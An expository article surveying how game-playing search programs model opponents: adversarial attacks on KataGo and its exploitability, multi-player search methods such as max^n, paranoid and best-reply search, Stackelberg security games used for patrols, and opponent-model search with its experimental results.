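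The network's design might explain this. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that a convolutional network learns a local test of whether a group is safe, and that this test fails on larger groups. The transformer experiment counts against this, at least as the whole explanation. Even without further training, the original attacker won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 simulations. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the cause is probably self-play training or something common to neural networks, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the error.

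Self-play does not always leave a program easy to exploit. *GARIP* (2026) trained programs for several small games and then trained new opponents to beat them. In a piece-dropping game on a 3 by 4 board, programs trained by plain self-play were the hardest to exploit, and the new opponents won only about 25% of the time. The study's explanation is that training in this game avoided cycles in which each version learns to beat the last one without getting better overall. Go is vastly larger, so the result may not hold there.

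Too little search also contributes to KataGo's losses. The researchers who built the ring attacker took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 simulations per move and returned to the last position in each that it could still have won. KataGo found a winning move in five of these positions with 50,000 simulations, and in eight with 500,000. The attacker in these games was an earlier version that had trained only against weaker search. The researchers also took five positions from games in which the final attacker had beaten KataGo at a million simulations. Even with a billion simulations, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

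The final attacker probably learned to hide its traps better. In games at ten million simulations, KataGo's decisive mistake came about eight moves before the capture, up from about six in the earlier games.

### Does self-play approach minimax play?

There are good theoretical reasons to expect a strong search program to be hard for a weaker player to beat. Some idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, and UCT's averages approach the minimax values. Neither result shows how close a program with limited training and search will come to either.

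The attacker's results give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. If a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and the players alternate colours, two perfect players would average 0. At 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo won about 2.7% of its games against the attacker, an average of −0.95, so its exploitability is at least 0.95 out of a possible 1. At ten million simulations the bound falls to about 0.44, though this is based on only 50 games. A better attacker could raise either bound.

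So KataGo's play is far from minimax in the worst case, even though it does well against ordinary opponents. Similar attacks have succeeded against other programs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* notes that Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against a copy of AlphaZero in Go, and that the attacker won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when the copy ran 800 simulations per move.

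In nearly all of these experiments, the program loses less often as it searches more. *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary of its work, reports that the new ring attack on the December 2023 network won 65% of its games at 4,096 simulations but only 27% at 65,536. Someone who needs a stronger defence today can get one by letting the program search longer.

Part of the improvement, however, comes from the attacker's limits. Its search assumed that KataGo would play the network's first choice without searching, an assumption that becomes less accurate as KataGo searches more. The attacker lost nine of 50 games against KataGo at a million simulations, and in five of those losses it had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. When the researchers let it also simulate some of KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five positions, though one took 100,000 simulated visits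 for each of KataGo's replies. An attacker with more computation would therefore win some of the games that KataGo's extra search saves.

Other researchers avoid estimates where they can. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) cites the attacks on KataGo as a known weakness of AlphaZero-style programs and examines programs that prove whether a group of stones can survive. Such a program finds a region of the board that contains every move that matters to the group, and searches every relevant reply inside it. The study analyses 83 full-board problems that these programs solved. A proof holds against any opponent but covers only that group, and nobody can yet solve a whole game on the full board this way.

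## What does a planner assume the opponent wants?

Chess and Go are zero-sum games, so their programs need only one number for each position. In many other situations, the opponent's payoffs may partly agree with the planner's, so the planner has to assume something about what the opponent wants. Minimax search assumes that the opponent wants the exact opposite of what the planner wants.

### The price of a guarantee

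Suppose the planner can play L or R. R ends the game with payoffs (2, 2), where the first number is the planner's points and the second is the opponent's. After L, the opponent chooses between (3, 1) and (0, 0).

| What the opponent wants | Value of L to the planner | Value of R to the planner |
|---|---|---|
| The most points for itself | 3 | 2 |
| The fewest points for the planner | 0 | 2 |

Minimax uses only the planner's points. The worst result after L is 0, so it picks R, which guarantees 2 points against any opponent. But if the opponent wants to maximize its own points, it would choose (3, 1) after L, and the planner would get 3. Playing L risks 2 points to gain 1, so it scores more on average only if the planner is more than two-thirds sure that the opponent will choose (3, 1).

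An opponent who wants points might also pick (0, 0) through lack of skill, which would cost the planner just as much.

### Working backward with separate payoffs

The method that solved the five-counter game also works when each player has its own payoffs. The player to move picks the outcome with the highest payoff for itself, and the program copies both payoffs up the tree. Game theorists call this *backward induction*. In the example, the opponent prefers 1 to 0, so L is worth (3, 1), and the planner plays L.

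The result is a Nash equilibrium, but the game has another one. Suppose the opponent plans to answer L with (0, 0), so the planner plays R. Neither player gains by changing its plan alone, because the planner would get 0 instead of 2 by playing L, and the opponent gets 2 whatever it planned to do after L. The opponent gets 2 points in this equilibrium instead of 1, so even an opponent who only wants points has a reason to seem spiteful. Backward induction rules the threat out, because once the planner has played L, carrying out the threat would give the opponent 0 points instead of 1.

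Ties in the opponent's payoffs cause more trouble. If the second outcome after L were (0, 1) instead of (0, 0), the opponent would get 1 point either way, and L could be worth 3 or 0 to the planner. This can't happen in a zero-sum game, where outcomes that are equal for one player are equal for the other. A program that breaks ties by taking the first outcome on its list would record a value of 3 for L, without showing that the planner might get 0.

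Sturtevant (2003), in *Multi-Player Games*, gives an example from Hearts, a card game in which players try to avoid penalty points. Each player must follow the suit of the first card if possible, and the highest card of that suit takes all the cards played, called a trick. Whoever takes the queen of spades gets 13 penalty points. Three players have two cards left:

- Player 1 has the ace of spades and the 3 of clubs.
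- Player 2 has the king and queen of spades.
- Player 3 has the 8 and 5 of clubs.

If player 1 leads the ace, player 2 must play either the king or the queen of spades. If player 2 plays the king, player 3 ends up with the queen on the next trick. If player 2 plays the queen, player 1 takes 13 points. Player 2 gets no points either way, so it has no reason to prefer one card. Leading the 3 of clubs is safe for player 1, because player 3 then has to take both tricks. But a search that expects player 2 to play the king rates both leads as equally good.

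Sturtevant proved that in games with three or more players, a wrong assumption about how an opponent breaks ties can make the error in the calculated value arbitrarily large. One remedy that worked well in his programs was to assume that opponents break ties against the planner.

### Three or more players

In 1986, Carol Luckhardt and Keki Irani extended backward induction to any number of players with the *max<sup>n</sup>* algorithm. Each position has one payoff per player, and the player to move picks the outcome with their own highest payoff. *Paranoid search* instead assumes that all the other players work together against the planner. The two methods can give different results, as in this small tree from *Robust Game Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Sturtevant and Bowling, 2006). Player 1 is the planner, and player 2 replies.

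| Player 1's move | Outcomes player 2 can choose | Player 1's payoff under max<sup>n</sup> | Player 1's payoff under paranoid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3, 5) or (6, 1, 3) | 1 | 1 |
| B | (6, 4, 0) or (3, 5, 2) | 3 | 3 |
| C | (6, 4, 0) or (1, 4, 5) | 6 or 1 (tie) | 1 |

If max<sup>n</sup> breaks the tie by taking the first outcome, it plays C with a predicted score of 6, but it may get only 1. Paranoid search plays B and gets at least 3. It can guarantee this because it turns the game into a two-player game, where minimax still works.

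Paranoid search can be absurdly pessimistic. In one Hearts position that Sturtevant analyses, the planner takes no points if each opponent looks after its own score. Paranoid search assumes that one opponent will deliberately take the queen of spades, taking 13 points itself, to make the planner take 6. It therefore chooses a play that gives the planner a certain 5 points. Max<sup>n</sup> makes the opposite error by assuming that players never gang up. Nijssen and Winands point out that temporary coalitions do occur in games with several players.

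Schadd and Winands propose a compromise called *best-reply search* in *Best-Reply Search for Multi-Player Games*. Between two of the planner's turns, only the opponent with the most damaging move plays, and the others pass. This limits how much the imagined coalition can do. But many games don't allow passing, so the search may examine positions that could never arise. Esser, Gras and colleagues fixed this in *Improving Best-Reply Search* with BRS+, in which each of the other opponents plays the move that a simple ranking puts first.

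### What each method can skip

Alpha-beta pruning works in paranoid search, but it saves less than in a two-player game because the search has to check the replies of more than one opponent. With three players, opponents move on two plies out of three. In the best case, the search visits a number of leaves that grows as *b*<sup>(*n*−1)*d*/*n*</sup>, where *n* is the number of players, *b* the number of moves per position and *d* the depth. With two players, this is *b*<sup>*d*/2</sup>.

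Max<sup>n</sup> can skip much less, and only if the players' scores have a known maximum total. Suppose the players share 10 points and player 1 can already get 5 elsewhere. If player 2 finds a reply worth 6, player 1 can get at most 4 in this position, so the search can skip the remaining replies. With three or more players, two players' scores rarely add up to the maximum total, and on average the saving is negligible.

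Alpha-beta also makes cutoffs by comparing bounds on the scores of players several plies apart, and in max<sup>n</sup> these can give wrong answers. Even if player 1 would never accept an outcome further down the tree, player 2 might prefer it to the alternatives, so the search has to evaluate that outcome to predict player 2's move.

The differences are large even in a small search. With three players, ten moves per position and two full rounds of play, the tree has a million leaves.

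| Method | What it assumes about the others | Leaves searched in the best case |
|---|---|---|
| Max<sup>n</sup> | Each wants its own highest score | about 2,000, but on average pruning saves little of the million |
| Paranoid search | All combine against the planner | 10,099 |
| Best-reply search | One opponent at a time attacks the planner | 499 |

*Opponent-Pruning Paranoid Search* (Baier and Kaisers, 2020) measured tree sizes in four-player Chinese Checkers. Paranoid search examined about a tenth as many positions as max<sup>n</sup> at depths of 2 and 3 plies. BRS+ examined about a hundredth as many positions as paranoid search at 4 plies.

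Searching deeper did not always help, though. BRS+ won 48% of its games when it searched 4 plies against a copy that searched 3, but 89% when it searched 5 against 4. The fifth ply is the planner's own next turn, and a search that stops earlier covers only the current move and the opponents' replies.

Schadd and Winands found that best-reply search (BRS) beat max<sup>n</sup> in Chinese Checkers, Focus and Rolit. It also beat paranoid search in the first two games and matched it in Rolit. The advantage over max<sup>n</sup> may shrink as the number of players grows. Baier and Kaisers tested a generalisation of BRS+ that limits how many moves each opponent may consider. It won 95% of games against max<sup>n</sup> with three players, 88% with four and 71% with six. They suggest that assuming all opponents are working together becomes less realistic as the number of opponents grows.

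### What a wrong assumption costs

Sturtevant and Bowling measured how much misjudging opponents' aims hurts a player in three-player Spades. Players bid how many tricks they will take, then gain 10 points per trick bid if they make the bid and lose the same amount if they miss it. Each trick beyond the bid earns 1 point, but a player loses 100 points for every ten extra tricks. One kind of program tried to avoid extra tricks, and the other tried to take as many tricks as it could.

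To remove the effects of hidden cards and shallow search, they dealt each player seven cards face up and had the programs search each hand to the end. Every program used max<sup>n</sup> with a fixed assumption about its opponents. When that assumption was wrong, it was always that the opponents had the same aims as the program. The table shows the share of 600 games won by the programs that avoided extra tricks when they played against the trick-takers. A share of 50% would mean that the two kinds were equally good.

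| What the program avoiding extra tricks assumed | Trick-takers right about it | Trick-takers wrong about it |
|---|---|---|
| The right aims | 74.7% | 59.0% |
| The wrong aims | 53.5% | 44.0% |
| Only that opponents want to make their bid | 68.5% | 53.5% |

The program did 15 to 21 percentage points worse when it was wrong about its opponents' aims, enough to lose even with the better aim. It also did worse when its opponents were wrong about its own aims, because its search assumed they knew them and so mispredicted their moves.

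The last row comes from a new algorithm, *soft-max<sup>n</sup>*. It assumes only what is fairly certain about what an opponent wants, and treats the opponent's remaining choices as ties. It passes all the tied outcomes up the tree instead of picking one. It drops a move only if every outcome of that move is worse, for the player whose turn it is, than every outcome of some other move.

Suppose players 1 and 2 have each bid one trick, and the pairs below show how many tricks they would take.

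| Player 1's move | If player 2 wants many tricks | If player 2 avoids extra tricks |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (0, 1) |
| B | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| C | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |

If max<sup>n</sup> assumes that player 2 wants many tricks, A and C look equally good, so it may play A and miss its bid. If it assumes the opposite, it may play B and also miss its bid. Soft-max<sup>n</sup> keeps both outcomes of each move, so it can identify C as the only safe one. It still needs a rule for choosing between sets of outcomes. Sturtevant and Bowling took the set with the highest average value for the planner, though they saw no reason why its outcomes should be equally likely.

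With this caution, the program won at least half its games except against opponents who also avoided extra tricks and assumed the program did too. Against those opponents it won 46% of its games, compared with 37% when it wrongly assumed they wanted extra tricks.

A planner can also rule out aims by watching how the opponent plays. A player who gives up a guaranteed extra trick is not trying to take as many as possible. In 900 test hands with three possible kinds of opponent, the program could rule out at least one of them in about one hand in six. Sturtevant and Bowling warn that people may fit none of the candidate aims, so a program could soon rule out all of them.

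### Aims that depend on the score

What a player wants can also change during a game. In a game with only one winner, finishing second is worth no more than finishing last, so players who are behind have a reason to attack the leader even if it weakens their own position. Zuckerman, Felner and Kraus, in *Mixing Search Strategies for Multi-Player Games*, built this into a program called MP-Mix. Before each move, it compares the two highest scores:

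- If the planner leads by enough, it uses paranoid search, since the others will probably attack.
- If someone else leads by enough, it picks the move that leaves the leader worst off, and assumes that each of the others plays for its own score.
- Otherwise, it uses max<sup>n</sup>.

In a test on the war game Risk, with six players, two using each algorithm, and the attacking rule switched off, MP-Mix won 43% of the games, paranoid search 30% and max<sup>n</sup> 27%. These figures are for the best threshold tested, but MP-Mix stayed ahead over a wide range of thresholds.

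In Hearts, each program played against three max<sup>n</sup> players. The full MP-Mix won 32% of the tournaments, while a fourth max<sup>n</sup> player won about 23%. A version that attacked leaders but never defended its own lead won only 16%. An attacker gives up something to hurt the leader, while the other two players benefit without giving up anything.

Zuckerman and colleagues think the gain was larger in Risk than in Hearts because Risk players can hurt each other more easily. In more than 80% of sampled Risk positions, a player's choice of move changed some opponent's evaluation, while in Hearts the figure never exceeded 40%. Two games are too few to confirm the explanation.

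### A comparison across eight games

Earlier experiments used few games and hand-written evaluation functions. *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Multi-Player Perfect-Information Games* (Cohen-Solal, 2026) compared the main methods on eight games for three or four players, using evaluation functions learned by self-play. Each method played 2,700 to 3,600 matches per game against max<sup>n</sup> opponents, with 10 seconds per move. A win scored 100, a draw 0 and a loss −100. Without draws, a player as strong as its opponents would average −33 in a three-player game and −50 in a four-player game.

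The study also extended unbounded minimax, the method behind Athénan, to several players by having each player maximise its own score. The "safe" version plays the move that the search followed most often, not the one with the highest value when the search ends.

| Method | Average over eight games | Blokus | Four-player Othello |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe unbounded max<sup>n</sup> | −16 | −45 | −12 |
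| Unbounded max<sup>n</sup> | −31 | −58 | −33 |
| BRS+ | −33 | −42 | −81 |
| Max<sup>n</sup> | −33 | −47 | −48 |
| Paranoid search | −33 | −37 | −81 |

The safe version was best, or tied for best, in seven of the eight games. Most of its advantage came from how it chose the final move, since unbounded search without that rule did little better than the older methods. The older methods performed about equally on average but differed widely in individual games. Paranoid search was the best method in Blokus, where players compete for space on a board, and among the worst in four-player Othello.

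All the opponents used max<sup>n</sup>, so they played for their own scores and never formed a coalition. This favours methods that assume opponents play this way. Paranoid search might do better against people who gang up on a leader.

Monte Carlo Tree Search can handle several players the way max<sup>n</sup> does, with each player favouring the moves that have the best average result for that player. With ordinary playouts, it averaged −71, but it was the best method in a four-player version of the game Amazons, where Cohen-Solal suspects the learned evaluations were poor.

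### Committing to a plan the opponent can see

If the opponent can observe the planner's strategy before acting, the planner can use what the opponent wants to steer it, as well as trying to predict those wants. In a *Stackelberg game*, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, sees it and responds. *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with a small game. The leader's payoff is listed first.

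| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 3, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 2, 0 | 4, 2 |

If both choose at the same time, the leader plays a, which gives it 1 more than b whatever the follower does. The follower's best reply is c, so the leader gets 3. If the leader visibly commits to b, the follower prefers d, and the leader gets 4. The leader does even better by committing to a coin flip between a and b. The follower then expects 0.5 from c and 1 from d, so it plays d, and the leader averages 4.5.

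The leader can do better by playing a just under two-thirds of the time, which still makes d the better reply and gives the leader almost 4.67 on average. At exactly two-thirds the follower is indifferent, so the tie problem returns. The usual solution, strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favor. This is fairly harmless here, because the leader can break the tie by playing a slightly less often.

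Police and security agencies use this idea to schedule patrols. A defender can't guard every target all the time, and an attacker may watch the patrols before acting. The attacker could learn from a fixed routine when each target is unguarded, so the defender randomizes the patrols, using probabilities chosen in advance.

The attacker may be one of several types with different aims. Suppose a defender has one patrol for a ferry terminal and a fuel depot. One type gains 4 from attacking the terminal unguarded and 1 from attacking the depot unguarded, and the other type's gains are the reverse. An attack on a guarded target gains nothing, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. Against the first type alone, the defender should guard the terminal 80% of the time, which limits the average loss to 0.8. If both types are equally likely, no schedule brings the average loss below 2, because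 protecting one target more exposes the other. The best schedule also becomes hard to compute with several types, according to *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets* (2018).

The probabilities a planner gives to each type of opponent are estimates, and some errors matter more than others. *Moving Target Defense for Web Applications using Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2016) studied a website that switches at random between configurations to confuse attackers. Misjudging how common skilled hackers were did no harm, because they used the same attack anyway. Underestimating the number of unskilled attackers led to a much worse strategy.

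### Patrols in Boston and Los Angeles

In April 2011, the US Coast Guard began using a program called PROTECT to schedule its patrols in the Port of Boston. Risk analysts gave each target a value based on factors such as possible deaths and economic damage. Each possible patrol was a sequence of areas with an activity in each. The program calculated how often to use each patrol, then drew the schedules at random. It used a model called quantal response to allow for attackers who sometimes pick a worse target.

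PROTECT treated the game as zero-sum for simplicity. Earlier programs for Los Angeles airport and the US air marshals had allowed for attackers who welcome the publicity of even a failed attack. Such an attacker's goals aren't the exact opposite of the defender's, so modelling them requires the agency to estimate a second set of payoffs.

Nobody can count the attacks that a patrol prevented, so An and colleagues evaluated the change indirectly. They compared patrol records from before and after it. Before, the Coast Guard patrolled much less on one day of the week and did not consistently visit the most valuable targets most often. Afterwards, the weekly pattern disappeared and the valuable targets got steady coverage. A team of mock attackers judged the new patrols a better deterrent, and crews reported more illicit activity with no extra boats. But the crews had also received better guidance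 on how to patrol, and there was no comparison port, so it's unclear how much the program contributed.

The Los Angeles Metro provided a more controlled test, with fare evaders as the opponents. The first patrol schedules failed because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting the officers, so the researchers added a way to continue after an interruption. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) reports that in a 21-day comparison in 2013, officers caught significantly more evaders with the new schedules than with the existing method. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) calls it the largest field evaluation of security games in duration and number of officers.

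The test shows that the schedules put officers where evaders were, but not whether evaders had studied the patrols, as the Stackelberg model assumes. That may matter less than it seems, because *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) identifies a broad class of security games in which the best strategy against an attacker who has watched the patrols is also an equilibrium strategy against one who hasn't.

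## Can a planner profit from knowing the opponent's weaknesses?

Some opponents have habits that lose games. Suppose the first player in the five-counter game never takes three counters at once, and the second player knows it. Donkers uses this case to introduce opponent modelling. The first player starts by taking one, the winning move, and the second player has three replies:

| Second player takes | Counters left | Perfect first player | First player who never takes three |
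|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | takes three and wins | takes one or two and loses |
| Two | 2 | takes two and wins | takes two and wins |
| Three | 1 | takes one and wins | takes one and wins |

Minimax rates all three replies as losses, but taking one forces a win against this opponent. Trying it carries no risk, because the other replies lose anyway.

Exploiting an opponent's weaknesses is usually risky. A move that invites a mistake is often worse than the safest move if the opponent doesn't make that mistake, so the planner has to predict the opponent well enough to justify the risk.

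### Opponents who sometimes err

A simple model describes how often the opponent errs without describing which errors it makes. In 1983 Andrew Reibman and Bruce Ballard proposed ranking the opponent's replies from best to worst and giving the reply with rank *r* the probability

$$\Pr(r)=\frac{(1-P)^{r-1}\,P}{\sum_j (1-P)^{j-1}\,P}.$$

*P* is the opponent's reliability. At *P* = 1 the opponent always finds the best reply, and near 0 it plays almost at random. With *P* = 0.7 and three replies, the numerators are 0.7, 0.21 and 0.063, which add up to 0.973, so the probabilities are about 0.72, 0.22 and 0.06. The search averages the values of the replies using these weights, as it does for dice rolls.

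Suppose move A gives the planner 3 whatever the opponent does, while move B gives it 2, 9 or 9, depending on the reply. Minimax plays A. But an opponent with a reliability of 0.7 finds the best reply to B with probability 0.72, so B is worth 0.72 × 2 + 0.28 × 9, or about 4, and the planner should play it. A is better only if the opponent finds the best reply more than six times out of seven.

Donkers points out that the formula does not account for how difficult a position is. It also assumes a strange opponent, one who ranks the replies with full knowledge of its own future errors but sometimes picks a lower-ranked one. Another weakness is that the probabilities depend only on the order of the replies, so the third-best reply has a probability of 0.06 whether it loses a pawn or the game.

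*Quantal response* takes the size of the error into account. The opponent chooses action *a*, which is worth *u*(*a*) to it, with probability

$$\Pr(a)=\frac{e^{\lambda u(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda u(b)}}.$$

At λ = 0 the opponent chooses at random, and as λ grows it chooses the best action more reliably. If three replies are worth −2, −3 and −12 to the opponent and λ is 1, their probabilities are about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.00003, so the opponent often makes small errors but rarely disastrous ones. The planner has to estimate λ from the opponent's behaviour, and the value of λ depends on the scale of the payoffs. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey (1995) extended the idea to games in which every player errs this way and expects the others to as well, and fitted the model to data from laboratory experiments.

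Researchers have also tested quantal response on people in simulated security games. Each participant sees how often a defender guards each target and what an attack could gain or lose, then picks a target. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (2013) reports 11,102 such games with 547 people. Its model replaced the attacker's expected payoff with a weighted sum of the chance of meeting a guard, the reward and the penalty, with weights fitted to people's choices. Defences based on this model did better than a cautious method that limits the damage from an attacker's errors without predicting them. Against security professionals, who chose more rationally than the participants recruited online, these defences still beat one that assumed perfect rationality, but their lead over the cautious method was smaller.

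### Predicting the opponent's reply

If the planner knows how the opponent evaluates positions, it can predict a particular mistake instead of assigning probabilities to all of them. In 1993 two research groups, one in Haifa and one in Maastricht, independently proposed a method for this called *opponent-model search*. It uses two evaluation functions, the planner's and the opponent's:

```
om(position, depth):
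    if the game is over: return the payoff
    if depth = 0: return my_evaluation(position)
    if the planner is to move:
        return the highest om(next, depth − 1) over all next positions
    else:
        reply = the move that minimax picks with the opponent's evaluation
        return om(position after reply, depth − 1)
```

The example below is based on one by Donkers. All values are from the planner's point of view, so the opponent picks the reply with the lowest value in its own column.

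| Planner's move | Opponent's reply | Planner's evaluation | Opponent's evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best reply | 7 | 7 |
| B | first | 8 | 6 |
| B | second | 6 | 7 |

Minimax plays A, because B could lead to 6. Opponent-model search predicts that the opponent will answer B with the first reply, which the planner considers a mistake, so it values B at 8, one point more than A, and plays it. If the opponent evaluates positions as the planner does, it will choose the second reply and the planner will get 6, one point less than A's value.

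The opponent's search depth can matter as much as its evaluation function. If the opponent looks only four plies ahead, a planner that looks eight ahead can set traps too deep for it to see. Donkers reviews experiments in Othello in which the planner knew the opponent's evaluation function exactly and searched deeper than the opponent. The planner did better than a minimax player that searched as deep as it did, but by 4 per cent at most, and the researchers did not show that the difference was statistically significant.

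An opponent may also be predicting the planner. Carmel and Markovitch (1994), in *The M\* Algorithm*, define a player as a strategy together with a model of the opponent, and this model is itself a player that may have a model of its own. Without a model, M\* is ordinary minimax. With one model it is opponent-model search, and with two nested models the planner predicts an opponent who is predicting the planner, perhaps wrongly. For example, a chess player who knows that the opponent expects them to take every free pawn can prepare for the traps that the opponent will set.

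Their checkers experiments used only one level of modelling. With a correct model, the planner beat ordinary minimax, and its advantage grew as the opponent's search became shallower or its evaluation function worse. A wrong model could harm its play. Donkers also points out that both players' evaluation functions included a small penalty for each piece left on the board, so both favoured exchanges, but minimax wrongly assumed the opponent would avoid them. Some of the gain may therefore have come from correcting this mistake about the opponent's aims, which any method that gives each player separate payoffs could also have done.

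Few planners know exactly how an opponent evaluates positions. Donkers developed *probabilistic opponent-model search* for this situation. The planner lists several opponent types, each with its own evaluation function and a probability. At the opponent's turn, the search finds the reply each type would choose and averages the planner's values for those replies, weighted by the types' probabilities. In the example above, a planner who thinks the model is 70% likely to be right, and otherwise expects an opponent like itself, values B at 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4. That is more than A's value, but B would be the worse move if the model were less than 50% likely to be right.

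Van den Herik, Donkers and Spronck report in *Opponent Modelling and Commercial Games* that probabilistic opponent-model search plays better than ordinary opponent-model search with the same knowledge and search depth, if the extra computation is ignored. It is also safer, because the planner can include its own evaluation function among the opponent types. But it assumes that the opponent picks a new type at random before every move. A real opponent usually keeps the same habits, so its early moves give information about its later ones that the search doesn't use.

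### Tests with perfect knowledge

Donkers tested opponent-model search in three games. In each, the planner knew the opponent's evaluation function exactly, which should have been the ideal case.

The first was Lines of Action. Each match had 60 games, and both sides searched to the same depth. Two of the evaluation functions were neural networks, and the third simply rewarded pieces near the centre. The table shows the planner's points out of 60, first with minimax and then with opponent-model search.

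| Search depth | Network 1 against network 2 | Network 1 against simple function | Simple function against network 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 plies | 39 → 42 | 28 → 29 | 32 → 33 |
| 3 plies | 32 → 24 | 42 → 24 | 18 → 26 |
| 4 plies | 33 → 28 | 39 → 14 | 21 → 16 |
| 5 plies | 20 → 22 | 42 → 14 | 18 → 12 |

Most gains were small, but losses reached 28 points. In the middle column, the planner won comfortably with minimax but lost badly when it could predict its opponent.

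The second test was a chess endgame, king and queen against king and rook. The side with the queen can force a win from both positions that Donkers used, but the winning moves are hard to find. In 1977 the program Belle, which had a database with the exact result of every position, defended these two positions against the grandmaster Walter Browne. He failed to win the first and won the second. Peter Jansen later found that a defending program did better against people than a perfect defender if it used knowledge of how people play and could choose slightly worse moves to provoke errors.

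Donkers replaced the human with the chess program Crafty, which played without the database, and measured how long the defender could hold out. From the first position, ordinary defence lasted 37.4 moves on average, and opponent-model search lasted longer at every setting, up to 42.2 moves. From the second, ordinary defence lasted 40.3 moves, but opponent-model search did significantly worse at seven of eleven settings.

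But after the first move, the two positions are mirror images, so the results should have been about the same. Even the ordinary defence lasted almost three moves longer from one than from the other, a difference about as large as most of the effects Donkers was trying to measure. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether opponent-model search helps in this endgame.

The third test was bao, an East African game of the Mancala family, played on a board of 32 holes. Players using five evaluation functions of different quality faced each other. One player, South, used different methods against an opponent that always searched six plies with minimax. The totals below combine South's results with all five functions.

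| South's method | South's search depth | Depth used to predict the opponent | Wins in 2,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 6 | none | 986 |
| Minimax | 8 | none | 1,265 |
| Opponent model | 6 | 6 | 999 |
| Opponent model | 6 | 7 | 1,057 |
| Opponent model | 8 | 6 | 1,197 |
| Opponent model | 8 | 7 | 1,367 |
| Opponent model, only to choose between moves that minimax rates equally | 6 | 6 | 1,074 |

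Predictions are exact at a prediction depth of 7, because the opponent's six-ply search begins one ply after South's. At equal depth, opponent modelling made almost no difference overall. Wins for the player with the weakest evaluation function rose from 127 to 161 out of 400, but the strongest player's wins fell from 287 to 256. Two extra plies of ordinary search helped much more than opponent modelling. The best result needed both deeper search and exact predictions.

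The last row is the closest to the five-counter game. South followed minimax and used the opponent model only to break ties, which changed fewer than two of its roughly 20 moves per game. South still won more games this way than with plain minimax or unrestricted opponent modelling at the same depth.

### Why a correct model can make play worse

One reason is that opponent-model search takes more computation. Alpha-beta can drop a move at the first refutation, but opponent-model search has to find out which reply the opponent would choose and then evaluate that line from the planner's point of view. In Donkers's tests on artificial game trees, this took two to four times as many evaluations on average, which usually reduces the search depth by about one ply. In the chess endgame, the program with the opponent model also searched about one ply less deeply than Crafty in the same time.

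Searching one ply deeper can help more than modelling the opponent. In 1970 James Slagle and John Dixon modified minimax to favour positions with several good moves, an early way to allow for errors. In kalah, another Mancala game, this gained 0.21 stones per game over minimax, while searching one ply deeper gained 1.61. However, they searched only two plies ahead, where an extra ply makes a large difference.

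The computation needed for search can't explain the losses in Lines of Action, because both methods searched to the same depth there. Donkers traces the losses to errors in the planner's own evaluation function. These errors affect the two methods differently, as the following example shows.

| Planner's move | Opponent's reply | True value | Planner's evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | any | 6 | 6 |
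| B | first | 2 | 9 |
| B | second | 5 | 5 |

The planner badly overestimates the first reply to B, while the opponent evaluates every position correctly. Minimax values B at 5, the lowest evaluation among its replies, and plays A. The error has no effect, and would have none even if the planner evaluated that reply at 90 instead of 9.

Opponent-model search correctly predicts that the opponent will choose the first reply. But the planner wrongly evaluates that reply as a mistake worth 9 points, so it plays B and gets only 2.

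Opponent-model search can choose bad moves because it treats every disagreement between the planner's evaluation function and the opponent's as the opponent's mistake. It never values a position lower than minimax would with the same evaluation function and depth. At the planner's turns it picks the highest value, so it tends to choose the lines that the planner's evaluation overestimates most. Minimax is less affected by a single overestimate because the simulated opponent can avoid that position.

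Donkers gives two conditions that largely prevent this. The planner's evaluation function must be better than the opponent's, and it must never overestimate a position that the opponent doesn't also overestimate. An exact endgame database satisfies both conditions, but few other evaluation functions do, and a planner cannot easily check whether its own does.

The attacker trained to beat KataGo avoided this problem. It also predicted its opponent's moves, but it learned its own evaluation from games against KataGo. When it overestimated a position, it lost games from there and its estimate fell. The planners in Donkers's tests could not correct their evaluation functions in this way.

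### Opponent models in Monte Carlo search

An opponent model can also reduce the computation Monte Carlo Tree Search needs, especially with several players. In the video game Pommerman, four players move around a grid and try to blow each other up with bombs. At every step, each player has six actions to choose from and a tenth of a second to decide. Searching every combination ten steps ahead would involve about 10<sup>31</sup> positions.

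*Know your Enemy* (Weil, Czech and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways to shrink the search tree in a four-player game. The one-player search explores only the planner's actions and uses a fixed model to predict everyone else's. The two-player search also explores the nearest opponent's actions and uses the model for the other two players. This reduces the number of action combinations at each step from 1,296 to 6 for the one-player search and 36 for the two-player search. In both, a neural network trained on games between rule-based players guides the search.

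The one-player search won 78% of games against the rule-based players that the model imitated, and the two-player search won 91%. Equally strong players would each win 25%. Against a slightly different rule-based player in the official version of the game, the one-player search still won 78%, but the two-player search won only 66% and drew 32%. Weil and colleagues suspect that the two-player search played too defensively because it overestimated its opponents.

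Further training against the rule-based opponents produced agents that mostly waited for the others to make fatal mistakes. The one-player search won about 90% of its games this way. The researchers expect the same passive play to fail against better opponents.

In *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?*, Goodman and Lucas (2020) tested how accurate a planner's model of its opponent needs to be. They used a simple war game in which armies move between connected bases. The rule-based opponents differed mainly in how large an advantage they needed before attacking, from just over one to one up to ten to one. The planner could run only 50 simulations per decision.

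The planners tested were Monte Carlo Tree Search and an *evolutionary planner*, which repeatedly makes random changes to a sequence of moves and keeps those that improve the result. The evolutionary planner benefited from a model of its opponent only when the model was almost exact. Against an opponent that attacked at ten to one, it needed a model that attacked at nine or ten to one. With a less accurate model, it did better by assuming that the opponent would do nothing.

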